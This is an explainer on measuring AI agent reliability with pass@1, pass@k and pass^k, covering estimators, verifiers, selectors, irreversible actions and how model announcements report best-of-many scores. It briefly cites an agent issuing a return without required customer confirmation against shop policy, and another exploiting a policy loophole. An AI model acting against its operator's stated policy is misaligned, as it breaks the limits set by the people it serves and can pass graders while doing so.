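# Best-of-k success and single-attempt reliability in AI agents

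## What pass@1, pass@k and pass^k measure

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, querying a database or writing to a customer. The model reads the result of each action and then picks the next one, often dozens of times before it stops. An agent may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on another, so the result of a single attempt describes its ability poorly. People who test agents therefore use three measures, pass@1, pass@k and pass^k, which treat repeated attempts differently.

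Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over a set of tasks. Pass@k, which comes from research on code generation, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it with the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench*.

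### Attempts and hidden tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for grading each result. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for programming agents, every task is a real bug report from a public Python project. The agent edits the project's code, and the grader runs the project's tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any that passed before.

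Benchmarks for office work usually grade the state of a database instead. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 such tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. When the agent stops, a program compares the final database with the one a correct solution would produce. The agent fails if it missed a required change or made an unwanted one. Telling a customer that a refund is on its way doesn't count if the agent never issued it. The agent never sees these checks, because they would reveal the answer.

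An attempt is one complete, independent try at a task, with nothing carried over from earlier attempts. The agent can retry steps within an attempt. For example, if it writes a patch, sees a test fail and writes another patch, that still counts as one attempt. Li and colleagues restore the database for each attempt and run it in its own isolated session. Otherwise, an agent might find a half-finished refund from an earlier attempt, which would change the task.

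Attempts that start identically can end differently because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each at random from a range of likely candidates. Each token then becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so a small early difference can grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, making ten attempts at each of 500 tasks under each of twelve combinations of model, surrounding software and randomness setting. Two attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. Setting the randomness to zero only delayed the divergence (for one model, the median point moved from the fifth token to the 56th), because rounding in the arithmetic still varies with the hardware and with how the server groups requests.

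Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts to change a class in Django, a Python web framework, with randomness set to zero. The attempts were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for the class, and the other with a plan to check Django's source code. The first went straight to a single file and broke it by putting the new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, studied more of the code and passed. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to that difference in plans. One pair of attempts cannot prove this, but the early splits across the whole collection make it plausible.

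### Three measures, three questions

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, independently of its other attempts. Then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because the agent misses only if all k attempts fail, and pass^k is p^k. A benchmark's score on either metric is the average over all its tasks. The last column below gives the estimate from n attempts with c successes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

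| Measure | Question it answers | Value for one task | Estimate from n attempts, c successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Will this attempt work? | p | c/n |
| pass@k | Can it be done at all, given k attempts? | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) |
| pass^k | Will it work every time? | p^k | C(c, k)/C(n, k) |

When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k are equal. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% on every task the agent has any chance of solving, and pass^k falls towards zero on every task it does not solve with certainty. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) give single-attempt success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for an early code-writing model on three short programming tasks. Averaged over those tasks, pass@1 is 36%. Pass@10 is 63%, and most of the increase comes from the middle task, where the chance of at least one success rises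 from 17% with one attempt to 84% with ten. Pass^10 is 12%, almost all of it from the easiest task, where a 90% chance of success per attempt gives only a 35% chance of ten successes in a row.

Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, argues against large k with the example of a twenty-sided die. If rolling a 20 counts as success, the die has a pass@100 of 99.4%, even though it fails on 19 of every 20 rolls on average. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, complains that almost anything will look good at some fairly low k. This is a fair warning about how to read the number, but many attempts are still useful for finding out whether an agent can do a task at all. A pass@100 of zero is informative too, because according to Anthropic, when a leading model scores zero over that many attempts, the task is usually broken.

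Publications use different names for these measures. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use, reports pass@1 averaged over three attempts as "Avg@3", alongside pass@3 and pass^3. Its best model, Kimi-K3, scored 73.8% on Avg@3, 87.6% on pass@3 and 58.8% on pass^3, so even at k = 3 the choice of measure can change the reported score by almost 29 percentage points.

### Estimating the measures from a record of attempts

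Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k and pass^k from c, the number of successes in n attempts at a task. The estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. There are C(n, k) groups, and C(n−c, k) of them contain only failures, which gives the formula in the table. The estimate of pass^k is the share of groups that contain only successes. For example, ten attempts with six successes form 120 possible groups of three. Four of these contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so the estimates are 97% for pass@3 and 17% for pass^3. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the experiment they average out to the true value. Both require at least k attempts per task.

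Replacing p with the observed success rate gives the estimate (c/n)^k, which is too high on average. The explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) gives this as the formula for pass^k. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, so that its true pass^2 is 25%, and it makes two attempts. A quarter of the time both fail, and the formula gives 0. Half the time one succeeds, and it gives 25%. A quarter of the time both succeed, and it gives 100%. The average is 37.5%. The unbiased estimator gives 0, 0 and 100% in the same cases, which averages to 25%. The difference comes from the cases with one success and one failure, where (c/n)^k gives 25% even though the agent did not succeed twice.

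Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe the same error in general terms. Raising the observed success rate to the power k is equivalent to drawing k attempts with replacement, so the same successful attempt can be counted more than once. Because p^k curves upwards, overestimating p raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For k = 2, the average excess is exactly p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as the number of attempts n grows.

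Whether the shortcut's error matters depends on how k compares with n. In the explainer's example, with 70 successes in 100 attempts and k = 3, the shortcut gives 34.3% and the unbiased formula 33.9%, a negligible difference. Li and colleagues made 20 attempts per task and set k to 20. They used the shortcut to report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, but the model succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 68 of the 507 tasks, or 13.4%. They chose the shortcut knowingly, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so separates weak models poorly on hard tasks. Reporting a smaller k seems a better way to address that problem than reporting an inflated pass^20.

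The matching shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, instead gives estimates that are too low. Chen and colleagues found that this bias remained even when n was more than five times k. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, recommend the unbiased formulas whenever each task has at least k attempts. When there are fewer, they fit a statistical model of how success probabilities are distributed across tasks. With ten attempts per task and k = 60, their method reduced the average error in pass^60 from 12 percentage points under the shortcut to 5.

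Even with the correct formulas, estimates from few attempts are uncertain. Twenty failures in twenty attempts give an estimate of zero for every k, yet an agent with a 5% chance of success would fail all twenty 36% of the time. An agent with a 95% chance would succeed on all twenty equally often. In *Don’t Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues find that pass@k often ranks models in an unstable and misleading order, especially when attempts are scarce. More attempts also cannot make up for too few tasks. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks made the standard error look almost three times smaller than it was.

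### Two agents with the same pass@1

Two hypothetical agents attempt a benchmark of ten tasks. Agent A always completes six of them and never completes the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of completing each of the ten.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |

B's figures follow from the formulas: pass@8 is 1 − 0.4^8, or 99.9%, and pass^8 is 0.6^8, or 1.7%. A's figures stay at 60% however many attempts it makes. Putting A's overall 60% into the pass@8 formula would also give 99.9%, even though A never solves four of the tasks. This is why Milletarì and Kundu compute each measure for each task and then average the results.

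In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to plain accuracy scores because they don't show whether an agent fails on particular tasks or at random. Their consistency measure is (2p − 1)^2 averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A scores 1 and B scores 0.04. Running every task twice is enough to distinguish them, since A repeats its results exactly, while B, on average, gets different results on nearly half the tasks.

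A suits work that nobody will check, provided someone first finds out which six tasks it can do and sends the other four elsewhere. Running A more than once on the same task wastes money. B suits work where a failure does little harm and a success is easy to recognise, such as writing a program that has to pass thorough tests. It will need 1.7 attempts on average and very rarely more than eight. But if B issues refunds unsupervised, four in ten will go wrong, and the company can't predict which. Brooker accepts pass@k for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop, which are roughly the conditions that suit B. Anthropic likewise recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that customers expect to behave the same way every time.

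pass^k measures the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, not on k different tasks in a row. Suppose eight customers arrive, each with a request that is equally likely to be any of the ten tasks. A and B each have a 0.6^8, or 1.7%, chance of serving all eight, even though A's pass^8 is 60%. A fails as often as B on this mixed work, but always on the same tasks, so its consistency helps only an operator who learns which tasks those are and avoids them.

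Real agents fall between the two, though some are surprisingly close to one extreme. In tests by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 had almost the same pass@1, at 58.3% and 57.4%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all twenty attempts on 231 of the 507 tasks and failed in all twenty on 147, so its results were all or nothing on three quarters of the benchmark, much like A's. Kimi-K3 succeeded every time on 68 tasks and failed every time on 31, together a fifth of the benchmark. Its pass@20 was 93.9%, compared with 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Pass@1 therefore gives a buyer little reason to prefer either model, but pass@20 favors Kimi-K3, and a requirement that all twenty attempts succeed favors GPT-6 Astra.

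### Oracles, verifiers and selectors

B's 99.9% means that at least one of eight attempts will almost certainly succeed, but someone still has to identify it. Chen and colleagues pointed out that pass@k describes the best of k attempts when "an oracle" that already knows the tests picks it. Oracle selection, in this sense, means using knowledge of the right answer to choose a successful attempt. A benchmark's grader can do this because it has the hidden tests, but a company using an agent on new problems usually doesn't have the answers to check against.

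The company may have a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects an attempt, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. A spelling checker is a familiar example. If someone types "form" instead of "from", it underlines nothing, because it has no access to what the writer meant. This is a false acceptance, a wrong output that a verifier lets through. False acceptances also happen in benchmarks. Yao and colleagues note that an agent in τ-bench might issue a return without first asking the customer to confirm, against the shop's policy, and still leave the database in the state that the grader expects. Verifiers also reject good work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and got the customer a better result, but the grader failed it. Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are therefore all based on what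 a verifier accepted, which may differ from what was right.

A selector picks one attempt out of several without knowing the right answer. Majority voting, for example, picks the most common answer even if every attempt is wrong, whereas a verifier can reject them all. Chen and colleagues tried a simple selector for autocomplete, where a programmer wants a single suggestion and there are no tests to run. They picked the attempt whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model, which did better than picking at random but fell well short of the oracle.

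A system can also discard the attempts a verifier rejects and let a selector choose among the rest. Without a verifier or a selector, extra attempts don't raise the success rate. A user who picks at random among B's eight attempts still succeeds 60% of the time, and more attempts would not change that.

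## Theory: what repeated attempts can deliver when the checker is imperfect

Choosing among several attempts requires four conditions. The user must be able to undo failed attempts, or discard them before they take effect. The budget must cover several attempts. The failures must not all have the same cause, or later attempts will fail just as the first did. There must also be a way to recognise a success. Benchmarks are usually built to meet the first two conditions, and their hidden tests meet the fourth, but real work often meets none of these conditions.

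### Undoing a failed attempt

Suppose an agent should refund a customer €40 but refunds €400 instead. A second attempt starts from a different state, because the customer already has the €400. If the agent tries again without reversing the first refund, the customer may end up with €440.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The agent must be able to restore it without another person's help. No one outside can have seen, received or acted on the change. Even with perfect records, the refund fails the last two, because the customer or a bank must cooperate to return the money, and the customer may have spent it.

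Deleting a record can be worse. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible, along with settled payments. It puts a sent email or a booked ticket in a milder class, because the agent can send a correction or cancel for a fee. A better model or planner cannot remove these consequences once the agent has acted. Only using different tools or postponing the risky step can avoid them.

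A backup helps, but restoring one can erase other people's work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that someone else had since edited, the later edits disappeared. Merging the two versions worked if the edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone still had to resolve overlapping edits.

Resetting the agent itself is easy by comparison, but *ACRFence* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's saved state cannot undo what it did on external services. The paper lists reports of retries that charged customers repeatedly. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) covers 435 works, of which only 27 offer any rollback mechanism, and few of those deal with payments or deletions.

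The alternative is to delay the effects. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox until the whole task passes a check. An agent could then prepare eight refunds and send only one. This works less well when a later step depends on a response from outside, such as a customer's answer to an email.

### Cost and shared failures

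An agent that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to get its first success, which is about three at p = 0.3 and 100 at p = 0.01. Resetting the environment between attempts adds overhead. According to *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot takes considerable time and storage, and replaying the agent's actions instead is prone to errors.

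Most of the benefit tends to come from the early attempts, though. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied 185 collections of model answers with verifier scores. In the median collection, picking the highest-scored of ten answers came within about three percentage points of the best accuracy achieved with any number of answers. The study covered answers to questions rather than agents' attempts at long tasks, but the results suggest that a user who can't run hundreds of attempts may not lose much.

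Repeated attempts can help even less when they fail on the same problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and fairly small model that solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard for it, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

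### The ceiling on accepted work

Now suppose that failed attempts are free and easy to discard, and that the agent keeps trying until a verifier accepts. Let f be the false-acceptance rate, meaning the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong output, and assume for now that it accepts every correct one. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

- The output is correct and the verifier accepts it, with probability p.
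- The output is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The output is wrong and the verifier rejects it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).

A rejection leads to another attempt with the same odds. Write s = p + (1 − p)f for the probability that the verifier accepts a given attempt. The probability that attempt number j is the first one accepted, and is also correct, is (1 − s)^(j−1) × p. Adding this up over all j gives p/s, so the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

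p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. With a limit of k attempts, the probability of ending with a correct accepted output is (p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k), which rises towards p/s as k grows but never exceeds it. Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that makes all k attempts and picks at random among the accepted ones.

The table uses a verifier that accepts one wrong output in ten. In the remaining cases, the verifier accepts nothing.

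| Success rate p | Attempts allowed (k) | pass@k | User receives a correct output | User receives a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 30% | 30% | 7% |
| 30% | 10 | 97% | 80% | 19% |
| 30% | 100 | over 99.9% | 81% | 19% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 6% | 62% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 9% | 91% |

At p = 0.3 the ceiling is 81%, and ten attempts nearly reach it. At p = 0.01 the ceiling is only 9%. A hundred attempts at the harder task would include at least one correct output 63% of the time, but the verifier would usually accept a wrong one first. For the same reason, most positive results from a fairly accurate test for a rare disease come from healthy people. For 95% of accepted outputs to be correct, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 44 wrong outputs at p = 0.3, and about one in 1,900 at p = 0.01.

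In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude that if a strong model's pass@1 is higher than a weak model's ceiling, the weak model can't catch up however many attempts it makes. They found several such cases on short programming tasks.

The ceiling also has to be calculated separately for each task. Agent B from the previous section, which has a 60% chance on every task, has a ceiling of 94% with this verifier. Agent A has the same pass@1 but never solves four of its ten tasks. After one attempt at each task, the verifier accepts an average of 0.4 wrong outputs. Allowing A up to ten attempts at each task raises that average to 2.6 without solving any more tasks.

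When a verifier sometimes accepts wrong outputs, rejecting correct ones also lowers the ceiling. If the verifier in the table rejected half of all correct outputs, the ceiling at p = 0.3 would fall from 81% to 68%. Stroebl and colleagues consider such rejections a lesser problem for proof checkers, which never accept a wrong proof, because the system can just try again.

For small k, the ceiling may hardly matter. Iyengar shows that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most k × f, so with three attempts and a false-acceptance rate of 1%, they lower it by at most three percentage points. The formula also assumes a verifier that only accepts or rejects. If the verifier gives scores, the system can submit the highest-scored output, and the limit then depends on how often outputs with the very highest scores are correct. This rate can be higher or lower than the average for accepted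 outputs.

### When accepted errors are costly

So far a wrong output has counted the same as no output, but in practice it is often worse, since a program with a hidden bug may do more damage than no program. Let a correct output be worth 1, no output 0, and an accepted wrong output −C. If p is known, an attempt is worth p − C(1 − p)f on average. This value is the same for every attempt, so the user should either continue until the verifier accepts something or never start. With f = 0.1, the break-even value of C is 4.3 at p = 0.3 but only 0.1 at p = 0.01.

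However, users rarely know p for a given task, and each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values they observed for the model Llama 3.1 8B on short programming exercises. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. The model solves them 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every correct output and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table is calculated from these values, and each row assumes that the verifier has rejected all earlier attempts.

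| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Correct output accepted | Wrong output accepted | Worth making if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 13% | 22% | 0.62 |

Most easy tasks end after one attempt, so a single rejection cuts the chance that the task is easy from 58% to 17%. By the third attempt, a wrong output is more likely to be accepted than a correct one. The best k is therefore three if an accepted error does 0.7 times as much harm as a success does good, two if the harm equals the benefit, and one if it is twice the benefit. If the harm is ten times the benefit, even the first attempt loses 0.54 on average, so the best k is zero.

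These results hold even when attempts are free. In this model, if C is below about 0.6, another attempt is worthwhile even on a task known to be hard, so there is no finite best k. If each attempt cost money, the best k would be lower. Stopping early is even more attractive if a person can take over after the first or second rejection.

### Coverage and identifiability

The ceiling describes one kind of verifier. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) treats selection more generally by separating two requirements. Coverage means that at least one candidate is good, and identifiability means that the available evidence lets a selector tell a good candidate from a bad one. Pass@k measures only coverage. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) makes a similar distinction, in which coverage and the verifier's error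 rates together determine how far a method falls short of the best possible one.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that coverage alone doesn't enable a selector to tell good answers from bad ones. For example, an agent might propose each of 100 possible answers equally often, when exactly one of them is bad. Coverage is excellent, since any proposal is good with probability 99%. If a selector is then given answers 3 and 8, one of which is bad, it is useful only if it would choose the good one more than half the time, whichever one that is. But the agent's proposals look the same in both cases, so a selector with no other information chooses number 8 equally often whether it is good or bad. It therefore can't favor the good answer in both cases, however many more proposals it sees.

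A random pick would still be right 99% of the time here, so the example is no argument against making several attempts. It shows that a selector needs information from another source to beat a random pick. That information could come from running the code, checking a proof or looking up the shop's refund policy. Even majority voting, which uses no such check, relies on the correct answer turning up more often than any particular wrong one.

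A good test of an agent's finished work may also be little help in choosing its next step. Sunkaraneni and colleagues give the example of setting a logical circuit's inputs so that it outputs "true". Checking a complete setting is quick, but deciding whether the remaining inputs can still produce "true" after the first is set is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

### Amplifying a weak preference

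If the selector does have some information, even a weak signal can be enough. Sunkaraneni and colleagues analyse a procedure with two kinds of judge, typically language models. A critic looks at one candidate and accepts or rejects it. A comparator looks at two and picks the better one. The procedure discards any candidate that a critic call rejects, holds a majority vote on every remaining pair, and chooses the candidate that wins the most pairs. The probability that it fails to choose a good candidate is at most

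(probability that no candidate is good) + k²e^(−βm − 2rσ²).

The symbols in the second term are:

- k is the number of candidates, which may be finished outputs or possible next steps.
- m is the number of critic calls on each candidate.
- β is the minimum probability that one critic call rejects a bad candidate. Critics never reject good ones in this version.
- r is the number of comparator votes on each pair, an odd number so that there are no ties.
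- σ is the comparator's edge over a coin toss. Given one good and one bad candidate, it picks the good one with probability at least 1/2 + σ.
- e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

The term is the product of three bounds. A bad candidate passes all m critic calls with probability at most (1 − β)^m, which is no more than e^(−βm). If it passes, it wins or ties a majority vote against a good candidate with probability at most e^(−2rσ²), by Hoeffding's inequality. There are at most k² pairs of one good and one bad candidate.

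With eight candidates, ten critic calls on each at β = 0.2, and a comparator that is right 60% of the time (σ = 0.1), it takes 259 comparator votes per pair to bring the second term down to 5%. The number falls to 65 if the comparator is right 70% of the time and rises to 1,031 if it is right 55% of the time. Halving σ roughly quadruples the votes needed. These figures are worst-case guarantees, and far fewer votes can work in practice. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' own selector obtained 78% of the possible gain from eight attempts on SWE-bench Verified with five critic calls per candidate and five votes per pair.

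More critic calls would reduce the number of votes needed, but real critics also reject good candidates, so a strict panel of critics can discard the only good one. If each call rejects a good candidate with probability at most γ, m calls add mγ to the bound. With γ = 2%, ten calls add 20 percentage points.

For a task with several steps, the bound on the task's probability of failure is the bound for one step multiplied by the number of steps. To guarantee 95% success over 50 steps, each step's bound must be 0.1% or less.

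### When a judge repeats its errors

The bound assumes that repeated critic calls on the same candidate are independent, as are repeated votes on the same pair. It doesn't require independence across different candidates or pairs. It also assumes that the comparator is better than chance at picking the good candidate in every pair of a good and a bad one, not just on average.

Two comparators can each be right 60% of the time and still benefit very differently from repeated votes. The first has a 60% chance of being right each time it judges any pair, so a majority of 259 votes is almost always right. The second is always right on 60% of pairs and always wrong on the rest, so a majority of 259 votes is still wrong on 40% of pairs.

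Iyengar works through a case in between, where extra calls to the judge lower the ceiling. An agent succeeds 40% of the time. The judge always accepts 90% of the correct outputs and always rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong outputs, 60% are persuasive and pass a single call with probability 75%, while the rest pass with probability 5%, so one call accepts a wrong output 47% of the time. A majority vote over very many calls accepts all the persuasive outputs and none of the other wrong ones. This raises the false-acceptance rate to 60% and lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%. In general, majority voting lowers the ceiling whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances.

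Real judges can behave like this. On a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, and that nine calls to randomly chosen judges did no better than one. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. Developers therefore have to test whether extra votes help on their own task.

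Using different models as judges helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, n judges are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) independent ones. Kohli measured φ = 0.39, so the nine judges count as about 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would count as only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when unanimous.

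To test whether the judges made the same mistakes because some sentences were ambiguous, Kohli grouped the items by how much human annotators disagreed about them. This disagreement explained at most 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for a different panel, whose ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Neither panel was checking agents' work on long tasks, so the exact numbers may not apply there. But a user who treats nine approvals as nine independent checks will probably be overconfident.

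### Blind spots

Better judges can't help if none of the candidates is good. Sunkaraneni and colleagues split this risk into two parts. The first comes from tasks the agent could solve but happens to fail on every attempt, and it shrinks towards zero with more attempts. The second comes from tasks where the agent's chance of success is exactly zero. The share of such tasks is the agent's blind spot, and pass@k can't exceed 100% minus that share.

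An agent can fail a task twenty times in a row and still have some chance of solving it, so the share of tasks without a single success is only an upper estimate of the share it has no chance of solving. If the best-of-k success curve has stopped rising, that suggests the estimate is close but doesn't prove it.

Adding a second agent removes a blind spot only if that agent can solve tasks the first can't. Agents often fail on the same tasks. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B across mathematics problems. Splitting the attempts between the two models gained 1.6 percentage points, but would have gained five if their failures had been independent. On SWE-bench Verified, all 175 agent systems whose results Iyengar examined failed on the same 26 of the 500 tasks, though some of those tasks may be broken.

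## Published results that count the best of many attempts

The 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues that introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, made pass@k a standard measure for code. Researchers had used the measure since 2019, but this paper added the unbiased estimator and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems with about eight tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and with 100 attempts at each, at least one attempt passed the tests on 70.2% of the problems.

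Chen and colleagues also measured how much of such a gain remains when no tests are available for choosing among attempts. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. Using the tests to choose from 100 attempts raised this to 77.5%, while choosing the attempt with the highest average log-probability raised it to only 44.5%. The log-probability method's oracle-gap recovery, the share of the available gain it achieved, was therefore 17% (6.8 of 39.8 percentage points).

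Ranking Codex's attempts by total log-probability instead of the average could do slightly worse than picking at random, probably because every extra token lowers the total, which penalizes longer programs. The best amount of randomness depends on k. For a smaller Codex model, a low temperature (0.2) gave the best pass@1 and a high one (0.8) gave the best pass@100, since more varied attempts are more likely to include a success. A published pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore come from different settings, and a user may not be able to get both with a single setting.

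*From Codex to GPT-5.4* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that all leading models now score above 95% on HumanEval, so extra attempts can improve their scores very little.

### Thousands of attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. For most models and tasks, coverage c fairly closely followed the curve c ≈ exp(ak^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the logarithm of coverage by the same factor. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a coverage of 82.9% with 100 attempts and 98.44% with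 10,000. A curve through those two points gives about 95% with 1,000. But Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of the competitive programming problems even with 10,000 attempts.

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of selecting an answer on MATH: majority voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose by more than 15 percentage points, but the largest improvement for any method was only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

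The accuracy of majority voting levels off because a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts doesn't change which answer is most common. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that this accuracy approaches a limit that depends only on how often the model gives each answer. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

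A better selector might have chosen correct solutions more often. Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions with correct final answers, from an easier set of school mathematics problems, and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. Most of these answers were therefore not lucky guesses, and a selector that could assess the reasoning could have used it to help identify correct answers.

Brown and colleagues' best-known result is for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. At the time, the best single-attempt system solved 43%. The 56% includes every bug for which at least one of the 250 patches was correct, while the single-attempt system had to commit to one patch. Brown and colleagues treat the task as automatically verifiable because the project's tests can check every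 patch, but these are the benchmark's hidden tests, which a developer facing a new bug doesn't have.

The same problem affects the paper's cost comparison. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51, so the DeepSeek model saved about 13 cents per bug. Without the grading tests, a programmer might have to choose among five patches instead of reviewing one, and the saving would cover about eight seconds of that work at $60 an hour.

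An unreliable test is also more likely to pass a bad patch at least once when there are many attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same patch. If faulty patches passed such a test one time in 50, 250 of them would produce at least one pass 99% of the time. Removing the affected problems left the overall results similar, so unreliable tests don't explain the rise to 56%.

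### Three practices in model announcements

Developers now use repeated attempts in three ways when they report scores:

- **Pass@1 averaged over attempts.** Every attempt counts, including the failures. Repetition makes the estimate more precise but doesn't raise the expected score.
- **Best-of-k with a deployable selector.** The system makes k attempts and submits one, using only information that would be available in real use.
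- **Pass@k with an oracle.** The benchmark's own grader makes the choice.

Anthropic's September 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 has examples of the first two. Verdent, which has its own coding agent, tested the same model and listed the results in *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). The table also includes a result from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, and one for xAI's Grok 3 from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025).

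| Model and benchmark | Reported by | Single attempt | Several attempts | Number of attempts | Who selected, and with what information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | Anthropic | 77.2% (average of ten) | 82.0% | Not stated | Visible tests, then an internal scoring model; no hidden tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | Verdent | 76.1% | 81.2% | 3 | Oracle: the benchmark's hidden tests |
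| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench (analysing compiled programs) | OpenAI | 88.0% | 99.2% | 4 | Oracle: the benchmark's grader |
| Grok 3, AIME 2025 (mathematics competition) | Google | 77.3% | 93.3% | 64 | Majority vote; no outside information |

The two results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 82.0% and 81.2%, measure different things. Anthropic's system discarded patches that broke the project's visible tests, and its scoring model picked one of the rest, so 82.0% is the success rate of a system that could work on new bugs, at least for Anthropic, which has the scoring model. Verdent's 81.2% is only an upper limit for a selector choosing among its three attempts. Verdent argues that pass@3 is close to how developers work, because they try something, see it fail, roll back and try again. This is true only if developers notice the failure, and the benchmark uses hidden tests to detect it.

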